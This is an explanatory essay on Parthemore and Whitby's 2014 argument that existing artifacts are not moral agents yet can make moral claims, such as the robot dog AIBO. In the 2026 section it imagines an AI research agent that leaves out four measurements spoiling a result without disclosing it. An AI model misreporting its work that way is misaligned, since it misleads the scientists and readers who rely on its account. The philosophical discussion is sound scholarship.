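# Parthemore and Whitby's 2014 paper on why existing artifacts are not moral agents but can still make moral claims on us

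## The paper, its origins and its definition of a moral agent

Moral philosophers distinguish between beings that can do wrong and beings that others can wrong. Robots and computer programs are hard to place in these groups because some act without anyone directing each step and some look or behave like living things. In *Moral Agency, Moral Responsibility, and Artifacts*, Parthemore and Whitby (2014) argue that no existing artifact (a thing made by people, here mainly a robot or a program) meets the conditions under which it would make sense to hold it morally responsible, but that people should still treat certain artifacts with moral restraint. Their main example in an earlier conference version of the paper is a robot dog, which they think it is wrong to kick even though it is not responsible for anything. They also warn against treating autonomous military robots as if they could take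 the blame for a killing.

### Authors and publication history

Joel Parthemore works on theories of concepts, which try to explain what it is for a mind to have a notion such as "tree" or "lie" and to think with it. In his doctoral thesis at Sussex, *Concepts Enacted* (2011), he complained that cognitive scientists seldom state which theory of concepts their research depends on, and he developed his own. He was at the Centre for Cognitive Semiotics in Lund when he wrote the paper with Blay Whitby. Whitby, at Sussex, works on the social and ethical implications of computing, and he writes on his university page that he wants people in computing and AI to take a more responsible attitude to their work. His 1996 chapter on the Turing Test as a possible "blind alley" for AI and his 2008 article on the abuse of artificial agents both bear directly on the joint paper.

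Parthemore and Whitby published *Moral Agency, Moral Responsibility, and Artifacts* in the *International Journal of Machine Consciousness* in December 2014 (volume 6, issue 2, pages 141–161). It grew out of a paper they contributed in July 2012 to *The Machine Question*, a symposium in Birmingham that David Gunkel, Joanna Bryson and Steve Torrance organized as part of a congress in honor of Alan Turing. The abstracts of the two versions are almost identical, apart from the British spelling "artefact" and a few phrases, and the details of the argument given here come from the 2012 conference version. In the conference paper, they refer to an earlier paper on the conditions of moral agency, which was then still in press. It appeared in the same journal the next year as *What Makes Any Agent a Moral Agent?* (Parthemore and Whitby 2013; volume 5, issue 1, pages 105–129), though Lund University's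 catalogue still lists it under its 2012 title, *When is any agent a moral agent?*

### Agents and patients

Parthemore and Whitby take a moral agent to be an agent whom one can appropriately hold responsible for its actions and their consequences. The word "appropriately" matters because people also blame objects, such as printers, that are not moral agents. A moral patient is a being that others can wrong, whether or not anyone can hold it responsible. Behdadi and Munthe use "moral patient" in this sense in *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency* (2020), a critical review of the debate about machines as moral agents. John Basl, whose paper follows Parthemore and Whitby's in the symposium proceedings, describes a moral patient as having a welfare that others must consider when they decide what to do.

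An ordinary adult is both a moral agent and a moral patient, but an infant is only a patient. It is wrong to hurt her, but nobody holds her responsible when she pulls her brother's hair. A dog is in much the same position. Its owner may scold it to change its behavior, and a court may make the owner pay for a bite, but neither implies that the dog is morally at fault. Infants and dogs act, so the capacity to act is not enough for moral agency. Semler (2025) similarly says in *Moral Agency without Consciousness* that toddlers are agents but not moral agents, because they lack moral concepts.

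A moral agent is not responsible for everything it does. An adult who trips on a loose stair and knocks over a stranger is still a moral agent, even though the fall may not be her fault. Behdadi and Munthe cite the 2013 paper for the widely shared view that moral agency is necessary but not sufficient for moral responsibility.

Parthemore and Whitby's definition requires a moral agent to produce the right outcomes for the right reasons and by the right means. If neither an infusion pump nor a nurse ever gives more than a safe dose, their outcomes are the same. But the pump stops at a number an engineer chose, while the nurse holds back because an overdose would harm the patient. She can explain this to a relative, and people could blame her if she grew careless.

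Parthemore and Whitby connect this requirement to their broader view that right action requires suitable motives, means and consequences. They know that utilitarians and most other consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, will disagree, and they leave that dispute aside. They probably do not need to win it, because a utilitarian can believe that results alone decide whether an act was right and still think it pointless to blame something that had no reasons for what it did.

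### Looser definitions

Parthemore and Whitby contrast their view with that of Wendell Wallach, who has written with several colleagues on how to build machines that make moral decisions. Wallach, Allen and Franklin (2011), in *Consciousness and Ethics*, present this work as an extension of engineers' ordinary concern with safety. Once designers can no longer predict what a system will do in new situations, the system needs some way to evaluate whether its options are safe, appropriate and socially acceptable. They call a system that can do this "functionally moral". They also count any decision made with regard to its effects on others as a moral one.

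Parthemore and Whitby think this falls short of moral agency, because a system could fit the description without having the right reasons for anything. But the two sides are closer than they seem. Wallach and colleagues state that they are not asking whether artificial agents should have moral status, and at the end of their paper they expect that a machine worthy of the title "full moral agent" would be conscious.

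Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, depart much further from the ordinary notion. They describe a "mind-less morality" in which something can be a moral agent without free will, mental states or responsibility. Their criteria are interactivity (the agent responds to a stimulus by changing its state), independence (it can change its state without a stimulus) and adaptability (it can change the rules by which its state changes). Floridi and Sanders call the second criterion "autonomy". Behdadi and Munthe substitute "independence" because roboticists often call a machine autonomous when it merely runs without direct human control, which is far less than philosophers usually mean.

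Whether something meets the criteria depends on what Floridi and Sanders call the level of abstraction, the set of features under which an observer has chosen to describe it. Moral evaluation then requires a threshold on those features. An agent is good if all its actions respect the threshold and evil if any action violates it. For example, a spam filter might react to incoming mail, reorganize its files overnight and revise its own rules when users correct it. At its users' level of abstraction, the filter plausibly meets all three criteria, and if deleting genuine messages violates the threshold, it becomes evil by deleting one. Floridi and Sanders accept that on their approach animals and organizations can be moral agents as well, so a dog could be an agent and not only a patient.

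Behdadi and Munthe treat this approach as the clearest case of a functionalist view of moral agency, which holds that suitable behavior and reactions are enough. They contrast it with what they call the standard view, which requires rationality, free will or autonomy, and phenomenal consciousness (subjective experience). Deborah Johnson, a leading defender of the standard view, holds that an agent's own beliefs and desires must make up its reason for acting and must directly cause what its body does. Functionalists reply that people cannot directly inspect each other's mental states, and ascribe moral agency to each other from what they can observe. They conclude that moral agency consists in those observable features.

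Parthemore and Whitby take the standard view of moral agency and set more requirements than most. For them, a moral agent must be embodied and embedded in a moral community, alive, conceptually sophisticated, self-aware, and able to communicate through signs.

It is less clear how much of the disagreement goes beyond the meaning of "moral agent". Floridi and Sanders want to be able to call a program a source of evil and then censure or reprogram it, but they do not want to blame it. Parthemore and Whitby could accept this without calling the program a moral agent. Behdadi and Munthe suspect that participants in the debate use many different concepts of moral agency, often without explaining them, and disagree less than they think. They would rather stop looking for the conditions of moral agency and ask to what extent artifacts should take part in practices such as assigning responsibility.

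This complaint applies less to Parthemore and Whitby than to many others, since they say at the outset which concept they mean. Their definition even includes part of the question that Behdadi and Munthe want to ask, because it depends on when it is appropriate to hold something responsible. But the definition alone does not specify which capacities an agent needs. Semler starts from a very similar definition, roughly that a moral agent can act from moral reasons and can be morally responsible, and argues that such an agent need not be conscious.

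### Why the question about artifacts is a red herring

In the 2013 paper, Parthemore and Whitby approached moral agency by asking what it would take for an artifact to have it. They concluded that this question was a useful way into the discussion but "ultimately misleading", and they call it a red herring in the abstracts of both later versions. They think the bigger question is what it takes for any agent to be a conscious moral agent. On this view, a robot would need the same things as anyone else to be responsible, so they do not require that a moral agent have evolved naturally or have a normal life history. They consider an artificial moral agent conceivable and, on the face of it, theoretically possible.

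Other skeptics do count a machine's origin against it. Johnson argues that computer systems will always be products of human behavior and decisions, however independently they come to operate. Behdadi and Munthe report that several philosophers have pointed out a problem with this argument. Parents contribute a child's genes and much of its upbringing, so a rule that disqualified every agent shaped by others would disqualify human beings too. Parthemore and Whitby avoid this problem because their case against existing robots rests on capacities the robots lack, and would apply equally to a living creature that lacked them.

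### From a pass-or-fail test to a map

One way to find out whether an agent qualifies would be to test it. In 2000 Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser proposed a Moral Turing Test, a version of Turing's imitation game in which the conversation is about morality. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the interrogator cannot reliably tell which is which.

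Parthemore and Whitby allow that such a test may have merits for people who, like Allen and his colleagues, care mainly about the results of actions. They also doubt that Turing meant his game as a test. Following Whitby's 1996 chapter, they read it as a thought experiment about human attitudes, meant to get readers to think about thinking.

Their main objection is that if moral agency is fitness to be held responsible, a litmus test for it would be "grossly unethical", because simply failing it would lead to far too many unwarranted conclusions and consequences. They add that no such general test exists for humans and that, as far as they know, nobody has seriously proposed one.

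The objection is easiest to see in the case of someone who wrongly fails the test. A person whom others no longer hold answerable for her actions escapes blame, but she is also likely to lose her say in decisions that a responsible adult would make for herself. It is doubtful that this makes every sharp line unethical. Many legal systems set a minimum age of criminal responsibility, even though children on either side of it may differ very little. But the age limit is a rule of thumb for a whole group and is not meant to detect moral agency in a particular child, as the Moral Turing Test would be meant to do for a particular machine. Bohn defends the test in *The Moral Turing Test*, Diane Proudfoot compared it with Turing's own test in 2024, and Bohn published a further defense in 2025.

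Parthemore and Whitby want a description of a candidate rather than a verdict on it. They still name some minimum evidence, adapted from work by Albert Newen and Andreas Bartels on the concepts of animals. A candidate should be able to move from particular moral cases to general principles and back, should use this ability flexibly in unfamiliar situations, and should show surprise or frustration when something violates its moral expectations. They also propose to map the agent's "moral space", or how its moral concepts relate to one another.

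The tools for the map come from Peter Gärdenfors's conceptual spaces theory, which represents concepts geometrically. Each space has a set of dimensions, and things that lie close together in it are similar. Color, the usual example, has the dimensions of hue, saturation and brightness. These are "integral", meaning that one cannot specify a color on one of them without specifying it on the others. Parthemore's extension, the unified conceptual space theory, joins an agent's many spaces into one, with three axes that all concepts share: generality, abstraction and alternatives.

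The authors illustrate the axes with the concept LIE (capitals mark the name of a concept). Along the axis of generality, LIE is a kind of MORAL ACTION, which is ultimately a kind of CONCEPT. CHEATING ON YOUR TAXES is a more specific kind of LIE, and CHEATING ON YOUR 2012 INCOME TAXES is more specific still.

The axis of abstraction runs from concrete things to higher-order ones, and is easy to confuse with generality. A LIE TO COVER A LIE is more abstract than a plain lie because its object is another lie. The authors place a MASK, a physical object that presents a false face, toward the concrete end. A mask is not a more specific type of lie in the way that tax fraud is.

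One moves along the axis of alternatives by varying one or more of the concept's integral dimensions. For LIE, these include the choice of words, how many salient facts the speaker leaves out, and how much false information she includes. A man selling a car with a bad gearbox tells a lie of omission if he says nothing about the gearbox, and a lie of commission if he says it is new. Parthemore and Whitby take this distinction from Sissela Bok's book on lying. The map also lets one view the whole concept from a different perspective, with a lie as either an abstract object (the thing told) or an action (the telling).

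The theory comes with a mind-mapping program in which users can draw such structures. The authors reason that people can more easily scrutinize a concept, and therefore revise it, once they have made it explicit. A map might show that someone connects tax fraud with money and penalties but not with lying, and an investigator could then ask about that. The map would be only a snapshot, however. In *The Unified Conceptual Space Theory*, Parthemore (2013) locates concepts in the interaction between an agent and its environment and holds that they are never truly static.

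Such a map shows how an agent organizes and applies its concepts, but an agent might do this well without acting for moral reasons. Semler grants that some existing AI systems can use moral concepts accurately and appropriately, but doubts that using them is enough for possessing them. Parthemore and Whitby can respond to this doubt because they insist, with the semiotician Jordan Zlatev, that a model of a moral agent is not a moral agent. A program with an impressive map would still have to meet their other requirements. It is also unclear how well the mapping works in practice. The map of LIE is Parthemore and Whitby's own illustration, not a record of any agent they examined. In March 2014, Parthemore wrote in *Specification of the Unified Conceptual Space* that there had been little empirical investigation of rival theories of concepts, with limited work on Gärdenfors's theory as the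 one obvious exception.

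## What moral agency requires and why existing artifacts lack it

Parthemore and Whitby arrange their requirements for moral agency in layers, an idea they take from Jordan Zlatev. In *The semiotic hierarchy*, Zlatev (2009) distinguishes four levels of meaning: life, consciousness, the sign function (the ability to use one thing to represent another) and language. Each level depends on the one before it. Sugar has value for a bacterium because it keeps the bacterium alive. A dog, which is conscious, also experiences its food. A toddler who has the sign function can ask for a biscuit by pointing to a picture of one before she can say the word.

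Parthemore and Whitby argue that holding someone to account assumes that her actions are morally meaningful both to her and to the people around her, which is why a theory of meaning matters here. They adapt Zlatev's levels. They add a body and a community below life, which he takes for granted. They replace consciousness with concepts, because they believe that neither exists without the other, and make full self-consciousness a further level. They stop at signs and leave out language, because someone could show that she is a moral agent through gestures or pictures.

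### A body and a moral community

A moral agent needs other moral agents and a shared space of moral reasoning. Someone who breaks a promise is answerable to the person she made it to, by standards neither of them invented. A moral agent also needs a suitable physical form, so that she can carry out the actions others hold her accountable for and give them evidence that she should be held accountable. Parthemore and Whitby do not specify which forms are suitable. The range has to be wide, since a paralyzed woman who speaks through a computer is as much a moral agent as anyone else.

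Putting the community at the bottom is a little odd, because a shared space of moral reasoning consists of beings who already have concepts and signs. Zlatev's later revision of his hierarchy helps. In *Meaning making from life to language* (2018), he found the original too static and one-directional, and replaced it with five layers: life, subjectivity, intersubjectivity, sign function and language. The lower layers still ground the higher ones, but the higher ones now also shape the lower. On this view, a child can get her first moral concepts from the adults who scold her and later use those concepts to argue with them.

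### Life without biology

Parthemore and Whitby explain what they mean by "alive" using autopoiesis, or self-production, which Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela proposed as the mark of life. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that produces its own components. Those components continually regenerate the network and make it a distinct unit with a boundary. For example, a bacterium's chemistry builds the membrane that holds that chemistry together.

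Present machines are "allopoietic", meaning that something other than the machine makes its parts and sets its boundary. A robot vacuum cleaner may return to its dock to recharge, but it does not make its own motor, battery or casing, and someone has to replace them when they wear out. Its designers also decided where the machine begins and ends.

The definition does not require cells or DNA. Maturana and Varela even call organisms machines, because they define a system by its organization, which they think many different materials could realize. Parthemore and Whitby do not count an agent's origin against it, so they would not rule out even Swampman, a philosopher's imaginary exact copy of a living man that comes into existence by accident. Zlatev disagrees. For Parthemore and Whitby, then, an artificial moral agent would have to be a living artifact.

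Parthemore and Whitby require moral agents to be alive because, in their view, an action has to mean something to the agent herself. They agree with Zlatev that meaning depends on a system's intrinsic values, which serve to preserve its own organization, and that goals set by a designer do not count. A thermostat can keep a room at 20 degrees but loses nothing if the room freezes, whereas an animal that gets too cold dies.

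This sort of value falls far short of moral value, since a bacterium can have a stake in sugar without having any in honesty. People sometimes give up their lives for moral reasons, so more than her own survival must matter to a moral agent. Parthemore and Whitby could reply that life is only the foundation, but that leaves open whether anything else could be the foundation. In the conference paper, they endorse Zlatev's answer to that question without adding much argument for it.

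### Concepts, self-awareness and signs

Parthemore and Whitby believe that some animals have concepts, but they require much more of a moral agent. She must have an explicit concept of morality, including what being a moral agent means to her. She must also see how moral judgments are connected. For example, if it is wrong for her brother to read her diary, it is wrong for her to read his, and if several kinds of deception are wrong, another kind probably is too.

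Parthemore and Whitby also require a moral agent to have at least an implicit concept of a concept, which they expect to be their most controversial requirement. She does not have to be able to say what a concept is, and many people could not, but she must be able to turn her attention from the things she thinks about to the thoughts themselves. For example, someone who has been planning revenge can stop and ask whether she ought to be thinking this way.

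Self-awareness comes in degrees. Any user of concepts has some implicit sense of itself, like the sense that lets a dog keep its paws away from a fire. A moral agent also needs an explicit concept of herself as a thinker and as the one who did the act in question, "and not the person over there". Without that concept she could not hold herself responsible, and Parthemore and Whitby think it would then make no sense for others to hold her responsible.

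Finally, a moral agent has to be able to show others that she is one, using signs that her community shares. By "sign", Parthemore and Whitby mean something conventional that is used with the intention to communicate. An apology is a sign in this sense, but a blush is not, even though it may reveal guilt. This requirement looks like a condition for recognizing a moral agent rather than for being one. A woman who loses all ability to move or speak still knows that she lied last week. Parthemore and Whitby need some answer to this case, and could say that she keeps the capacity and has lost only the means to exercise it. In the abstract of their 2014 article, they keep all five requirements and repeat that a "private" moral world is not enough.

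### Necessary, but not by definition

Parthemore and Whitby believe that the five conditions are necessary for moral agency but not sufficient, and they call them "descriptive rather than stipulative". They claim that a researcher who attributes moral agency to something that is not alive must explain why and show that she is not just speaking metaphorically. They do not claim that a moral agent must be alive by definition, or even that moral agency is impossible without life.

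One can hold both views. A biologist may believe that life needs liquid water without making water part of the definition of life. If a colleague reports an organism that doesn't need it, the biologist does not have to call the report a contradiction, but she can fairly ask for good evidence.

Some of these conditions need more defence than others. Parthemore and Whitby ask why anyone should hold an agent responsible if it has no concept of right and wrong, and it is hard to think of an answer. Their definition of a moral agent largely supports that condition, but it gives much less support to the condition that the agent be alive. Someone who met a robot that understood what it had done, regretted it and tried to make amends might reasonably wonder why it also had to produce its own parts to count as a moral agent.

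Parthemore and Whitby call the list of requirements for moral agency insufficient because it remains abstract, which is not quite the right reason. "A closed figure with three straight sides" is also abstract, but it is sufficient for being a triangle. Abstraction instead makes the list hard to apply to a particular candidate, and their maps of moral concepts are meant to help with this.

### Claims of "minimal" machine consciousness

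Shortly before writing the conference paper, Parthemore and Whitby attended a meeting on machine consciousness where most researchers seemed to them to think they had already built something at least "minimally" conscious. The same researchers were often more careful in print, but Parthemore and Whitby thought two habits made such claims persist.

One approach was to reduce consciousness to a single measure or mechanism. Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory, for instance, uses a number, φ, to measure how far a system integrates information. If φ is the degree of consciousness, one can rank existing machines by it. Bernard Baars's global workspace theory instead describes a mechanism in which many specialized processes compete and the winner's content is broadcast to the rest. An engineer who equates consciousness with this broadcast can build it.

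The other habit was to leave it unclear whether words like "self" and "conscious" applied literally. Parthemore and Whitby respond with Zlatev's distinction between a model and the thing modeled. The distinction plainly holds for weather, since a simulated storm produces no rain, but a simulated abacus really does add. Functionalists think consciousness is more like adding, so the distinction does not refute them. They do, however, have to argue for that comparison rather than assume it in their choice of words.

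Parthemore and Whitby's main example is LIDA, a software model based on the global workspace theory. In each of its repeated cycles, a LIDA-based agent updates its representation of its situation, selects the part that most needs attention, broadcasts that part through the system and chooses an action. Uma Ramamurthy and Stan Franklin called the selection and broadcast "the consciousness phase" and wrote that LIDA has a "volitional self" because it represents deliberate actions. They suggested that a robot built on LIDA with a self system "might be suspected of being close to subjectively conscious".

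Parthemore and Whitby ask whether LIDA has a suitable body and surroundings, whether it is literally alive, and whether it is the right sort of concept user. They say the answers remain "unclear", at least to them. Yet in the next paragraph they conclude that no existing artifact they know of meets their standard.

If nobody has shown that LIDA is a moral agent, people have no good reason to treat it as responsible. But this does not show that LIDA lacks moral agency, since it might qualify without anyone knowing. Parthemore and Whitby themselves separate the requirements for having moral agency from those for attributing it, and their appeal to the burden of proof establishes a conclusion only about attributing it to LIDA.

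Parthemore and Whitby could have reached a stronger conclusion than that LIDA's status is unclear. They point out that none of the researchers they know of claims to have made something alive, and LIDA does not produce its own components. If life is strictly necessary for moral agency, LIDA is not a moral agent. But to conclude this, they would have to defend life as a firm condition, and they have just said that life and moral agency might be separable. The weaker conclusion may be enough for practical purposes. A hospital deciding whether to blame a program for an error needs to know only that there is no good case for doing so.

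### Moral agency without feeling

Semler lists both joint journal articles among works that presuppose consciousness "more implicitly", but in the conference version Parthemore and Whitby explicitly say that consciousness is one of their requirements. They are less explicit about which kind of consciousness they mean. Semler's target is phenomenal consciousness, or subjective experience, while Parthemore and Whitby connect consciousness to structured thought "however precisely one defines" it.

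Semler examines four capacities that a moral agent needs and argues that each is possible without experience:

- **Action.** To act intentionally, an agent needs beliefs, desires and intentions. A woman who believes that Switzerland is a country and packs her passport need not feel anything in believing it. Semler understands desire mainly by its role in producing action, so she thinks it need not involve feeling either.
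- **Moral concepts.** An agent that had never felt pain would lack one part of the concept. But it could know that those in pain want it to stop, that causing pain is bad and how pain changes behavior. Semler thinks this is enough to know what its obligations are.
- **Responsiveness to moral reasons.** A man can take a quick way home that would injure a bystander or a slower one that would hurt nobody. He must notice the danger, count it against the quick way and change his route because of it. None of these steps requires a feeling.
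- **Moral understanding.** Semler adopts a list of abilities from Alison Hills, such as following an explanation of why something is wrong, giving one in one's own words and applying it to a similar case. She thinks an agent can do all this by reasoning, and can represent how other people feel without sharing it.

She still requires access consciousness, meaning that information in one mental state is available to others, such as memory and reasoning. A robot could in principle have this without any subjective experience.

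If Semler is right, Parthemore and Whitby have to give up the claim that there are no concepts without consciousness, at least where consciousness means experience. They would also have to understand self-awareness as an ability to represent oneself as the responsible party, whether or not this feels like anything. They could still require sophisticated moral concepts, and Semler has a similar requirement. They could also still require signs, which her agent needs to follow and give explanations. She does not argue against the need for a body, a community or life.

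In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) defends the view that Semler rejects. Suppose someone asks a creature that has never felt pain to get off her foot because it hurts. The creature moves, but Véliz doubts that it has responded to her reason, since it has no idea what hurting is. She argues that a being without feelings cannot value anything, and so cannot act for moral reasons. She doesn't require a moral agent to have felt every kind of pain, only enough to know what pleasure and pain are like.

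Semler replies that people routinely understand the moral importance of experiences they have never had. For example, many people understand why it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, even though nobody knows what that suffering is like. She admits that the people in her examples are all conscious, and that her claim is partly speculative because nothing yet exists that has moral understanding without consciousness. She therefore claims only to have shifted the burden of proof to those who think some experience is needed.

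This puts Véliz at odds with Parthemore and Whitby, who place the burden of proof on anyone who wants to drop a requirement for moral agency. Neither side can win by assigning that burden to the other, because their underlying disagreement is about what it takes for something to matter to an agent. Véliz thinks it takes feeling, while Parthemore and Whitby, following Zlatev, trace it to an organism's need to maintain itself. If Semler is right that anything that functions as a desire is a desire, things may matter to an agent that has neither feelings nor a need to maintain itself.

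### A language-model agent in 2026

The artifacts Parthemore and Whitby had in mind could not hold much of a conversation about morality. *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* (Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock, 2026) describes systems that can plan a study, analyze data and draft a paper under human supervision. Suppose one of these agents leaves out four measurements that spoil a result, without saying so in the draft.

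An AI research agent works among people, but it is not clear that it belongs to their moral community. Most journals refuse to list AI systems as authors because such systems cannot answer for the work. That refusal follows from the judgment that they are not moral agents, so it cannot also be evidence for that judgment. As for having a body, Resnik and colleagues report that most research agents still operate only in the digital world, though some run laboratories where robots handle chemicals and biological samples. These agents can at least carry out physical actions for which someone might be blamed.

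The model is not alive in the sense of autopoiesis. It may fix a bug in its own code, but people make its chips, supply its electricity and decide when to replace it. Whether this matters is as disputed as it was in 2014. Rousse (2026), in *Toward Criteria for Artificial Self-Consciousness*, notes that only living systems have so far given convincing signs of experience. Rousse sees strong arguments that life is necessary for experience, but treats the question as empirical and still open.

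Machines have changed most in their use of concepts and signs. In 2012, Parthemore and Whitby wrote that no machine had quite met Turing's modest prediction that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of identifying the machine after five minutes. Resnik and colleagues now take it as established that language models pass the Turing test. If asked about the missing measurements, the agent could explain why selective reporting is wrong, compare it with hiding a drug's side effects and write a decent apology.

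Philosophers still disagree about what this ability is. Resnik and colleagues hold that a moral agent must understand its duties and have an internal motivation to fulfill them. They find too little evidence that current research agents meet these requirements, because it is not clear that the agents have such things as a body, consciousness, self-awareness or moral emotions. They acknowledge that some philosophers require less and attribute a degree of moral agency to current systems. The apology is weak evidence either way, since a system that has learned from many human apologies could produce a good one whether or not it held itself responsible.

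Apart from not being alive, the research agent seems to differ most from a human researcher in self-awareness. The agent can write "I left out four measurements", but Rousse argues using the word "I" is not enough. A responsible subject treats what it has said as a commitment. It keeps that commitment over time, notices when new evidence conflicts with it, and revises it because it was mistaken. Rousse thinks current language models do none of this. They often give up a correct answer as soon as a user objects, and in standard deployments they don't retain what they learn from one conversation to the next.

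Rousse's argument is conceptual, with no experiments behind it, and parts of it may not last. People also give in to unfounded objections, and developers could train a model to resist them. Saved notes could carry an agent's statements from one session to another. A harder problem is that companies retrain models, restore earlier versions and run many copies at once. If twenty copies of the agent worked on the study and the company has since replaced the model, it is hard to say which of them, if any, should answer for the missing measurements.

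A language model does best at the top level of Zlatev's hierarchy, language, and worst at the bottom level, life. If each level depends on the one below, the model only imitates the use of signs. Parthemore and Whitby would probably accept this, since they distinguish a model of something from the thing itself. But then an agent's fluency could not count as evidence of moral agency until someone had shown on other grounds that it was alive and conscious. Alternatively, Zlatev's order may describe only how living things came to have language, and a machine could acquire it another way.

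## Why it can be wrong to kick a robot dog

Whitby was worried about the treatment of robots before he wrote the joint paper. In *Sometimes it's hard to be a robot* (2008), he noted that people can become very abusive toward computers and robots, particularly human-like ones, and called for a debate before robots became common in homes. He asked whether people may treat artifacts in ways they may not treat humans and, if so, how much sexual or violent abuse of an artifact others should allow before they censure the abuser. He also asked whether designers may try to "design out" such abuse. He considered it urgent to put the answers into professional codes.

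The same issue of the journal carried two responses. In one, Thimbleby (2008) objected that science fiction portrays robots as human when they are machines, so any ethics of robots mixes fiction with fact. He asked for a more rigorous framework. Parthemore and Whitby's later argument is about one particular machine, which at least makes it easier to check.

### The AIBO argument

In the conference version of their paper, Parthemore and Whitby claim that kicking an AIBO, a robotic dog that Sony made from 1999 to 2006, is immoral in a way that abusing a laptop is not. The Christian Science Monitor's *If you kick a robotic dog, is it wrong?* describes a $1,599 model that supposedly had six emotions. A pat on the head made it happy enough to do tricks, while a hit on the nose made it appear hurt and learn not to repeat what it had done.

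They think people should take a "moral stance" toward the AIBO, which means treating it, in some limited way, as if it were a moral agent while knowing that it is not. Whether an artifact calls for this stance is a moral judgment, and they deny that claims about its consciousness can settle it. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. It is wrong to kick a living dog.
2. An AIBO resembles a dog in its appearance, its behavior and its role.
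3. Because of this resemblance, kicking an AIBO inevitably reminds people of real dogs.
4. An act that recalls a wrong in this way is itself wrong, whatever it leads to.
5. So it is wrong to kick an AIBO.

The argument fails at the second step for a laptop. People say that a laptop "ate" their file, but Parthemore and Whitby think such talk is much more limited because a laptop is so unlike a living thing. They do not state the fourth premise, but their argument needs it, and most of the difficulties concern it.

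Parthemore and Whitby call a robot dog's likeness to a real dog "moral resemblance" and give its three dimensions different weights. Appearance matters least, and an AIBO does not look much like a dog anyway. Its behavior matters more. Its role matters most, because Sony sold it as the sort of companion a dog is. Someone who kicks an AIBO is kicking something that she or someone else could be expected to relate to as people relate to dogs. Parthemore and Whitby call this their main reason for condemning the kick. A lifelike china dog would therefore have a weaker claim than an AIBO, even though it looks more like a dog.

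### How people respond to robots

Parthemore and Whitby say there is overwhelming evidence that people respond emotionally to artifacts. Users of Eliza, an early conversation program, had heartfelt exchanges with it and became angry when someone interrupted them. People who met Kismet, a robot built by Cynthia Breazeal, responded to it emotionally even when they knew which tricks produced the effect. Soldiers have bonded with the robots they used in combat.

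These cases support the claim that appearance matters least, since Eliza had no body. But they do not show that it is wrong to mistreat any of these machines. Parthemore and Whitby think abusing a battlefield robot is roughly as bad as abusing a laptop, despite the soldiers' attachment to it, so an emotional bond cannot be enough to give an artifact a moral claim.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence about robot abuse in *Beyond the Uncanny Valley*. They had 201 people each watch one of three videos, about 35 seconds long. In one, a man broke the legs of a six-legged robot one by one. In the others, people kicked and pushed a two-legged robot until it fell, or hit, shoved and taunted a humanoid. Viewers reported more anger about the two-legged robot (an average of 4.19) and the humanoid (4.12) than about the six-legged one (3.04). Facial analysis software also detected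 the most anger in those who watched the two-legged robot, which viewers rated as the eeriest.

The videos differed in the kind of abuse as well as the kind of robot, so the robot's form may not explain the whole difference. The written answers are a bigger problem for Parthemore and Whitby, who think the association with living dogs is inevitable. One viewer of the six-legged robot felt "a bit sad for some reason" but insisted that it had no feelings. Another saw "excellent training on how a robot can still function despite damage". None of the three robots was a dog, and an AIBO might have moved the second viewer too. Still, the answers suggest that such reactions are common but not inevitable.

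Even a universal reaction would not settle the moral question. Banks (2021), in *From Warranty Voids to Uprising Advocacy*, distinguishes whether a robot can be a moral patient, whether it ought to count as one, and whether people perceive it as one. She collected stories from 442 Americans about how humans might treat robots well or badly. Her respondents readily imagined robots benefiting and suffering from human treatment, but she presents this as evidence only of what people perceive.

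### Unseen kicks and robots sold for kicking

Suppose a woman kicks her AIBO in a locked garage and never tells anyone. If the act is wrong because it reminds people of real dogs, it can remind only her. Parthemore and Whitby could say that one person is enough, but then the kick would be innocent if she happened not to think of real dogs. They would do better to rely on the AIBO's role, which is the same whether or not anyone is watching.

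Sparrow's *Virtue and vice in our relationships with robots* (2020) gives a more disturbing example of an unseen wrong. A woman's former partner builds a robot that looks like her and sexually assaults it. Sparrow thinks this would be wrong even if the woman never found out.

He also imagines a man who buys a robot dog to beat it. It flinches, cowers and cries out, and he finally "kills" it with a baseball bat. This case is awkward for a theory that gives most weight to a robot's role. One odd customer does not change a product's usual role, so Parthemore and Whitby can condemn him if the robot was an AIBO. But if a company sold only robot dogs and advertised them as an outlet for anger, their usual role would be closer to a punching bag's than to a pet's, though they would still look and behave like dogs in pain. Either the company's marketing makes the beating much less bad, or behavior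 matters more than Parthemore and Whitby think.

Parthemore and Whitby also call the kick "intrinsically immoral" while saying that its wrongness derives from the wrongness of kicking a living dog. By "intrinsically" they seem to mean only that the wrong does not depend on the consequences. The two claims are consistent in that sense, but they would conflict if "intrinsically" meant that the wrong depends on nothing outside the act. Similarly, spitting on a photograph of a colleague's dead mother is an insult because of whom the photograph shows, whether or not the colleague ever hears of it.

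However, an act can resemble a wrong without being wrong. An actor might kick an AIBO in a film about cruelty to animals. The director intends the kick to remind the audience of real dogs, and it does, and the AIBO still has the role of a pet, but few people would blame the actor. Sparrow mentions a video that Boston Dynamics released in 2015, in which a man kicks a four-legged robot called Spot to show that it can keep its balance. Many commenters felt sorry for Spot or called the kick cruel, but the man seems to have done nothing wrong beyond upsetting them.

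Sparrow's own explanation handles these cases better. He argues that "cruelty" to a robot is wrong because of what it reveals about the person, since only a cruel person would enjoy "torturing" one. This applies to the man with the bat, and to the woman in her garage if she enjoyed it, but not to the actor or the engineer. He does not think kindness to a robot is a virtue, because kindness aims to benefit someone and a sensible person knows that patting a robot dog benefits nobody. Cruelty, however, can be real even when it cannot hurt its target. Sparrow admits he has not tested how widely people share these intuitions.

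Parthemore and Whitby could adopt part of this account by restricting the fourth premise to people who kick the robot as they might kick a dog, out of anger or for fun. But then the wrong would lie largely in the kicker's attitude, and the robot's resemblance to a dog would only explain how a kick can express that attitude.

### Kant's indirect duties

The AIBO argument is different from a similar, older argument about animals. Immanuel Kant believed that animals cannot be wronged because they are not rational. But he thought that people who are cruel to animals are more likely to behave badly toward other people, so we have an indirect duty not to be cruel to animals. Applied to robots, Kant's argument is that someone who gets used to kicking an AIBO may go on to kick a dog or a person.

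The argument depends on an empirical claim about habits, and the evidence is disputed. Sparrow compares the question to the long dispute over whether violent video games and pornography influence behavior. Many social psychologists find it obvious that they do, while many scholars of games and culture see little or no evidence for it. BBC Science Focus' *Robots are already with us* reports that research on robots is limited and has not produced a solid answer. It adds that beating a lifelike robot could instead be a healthy outlet for violence.

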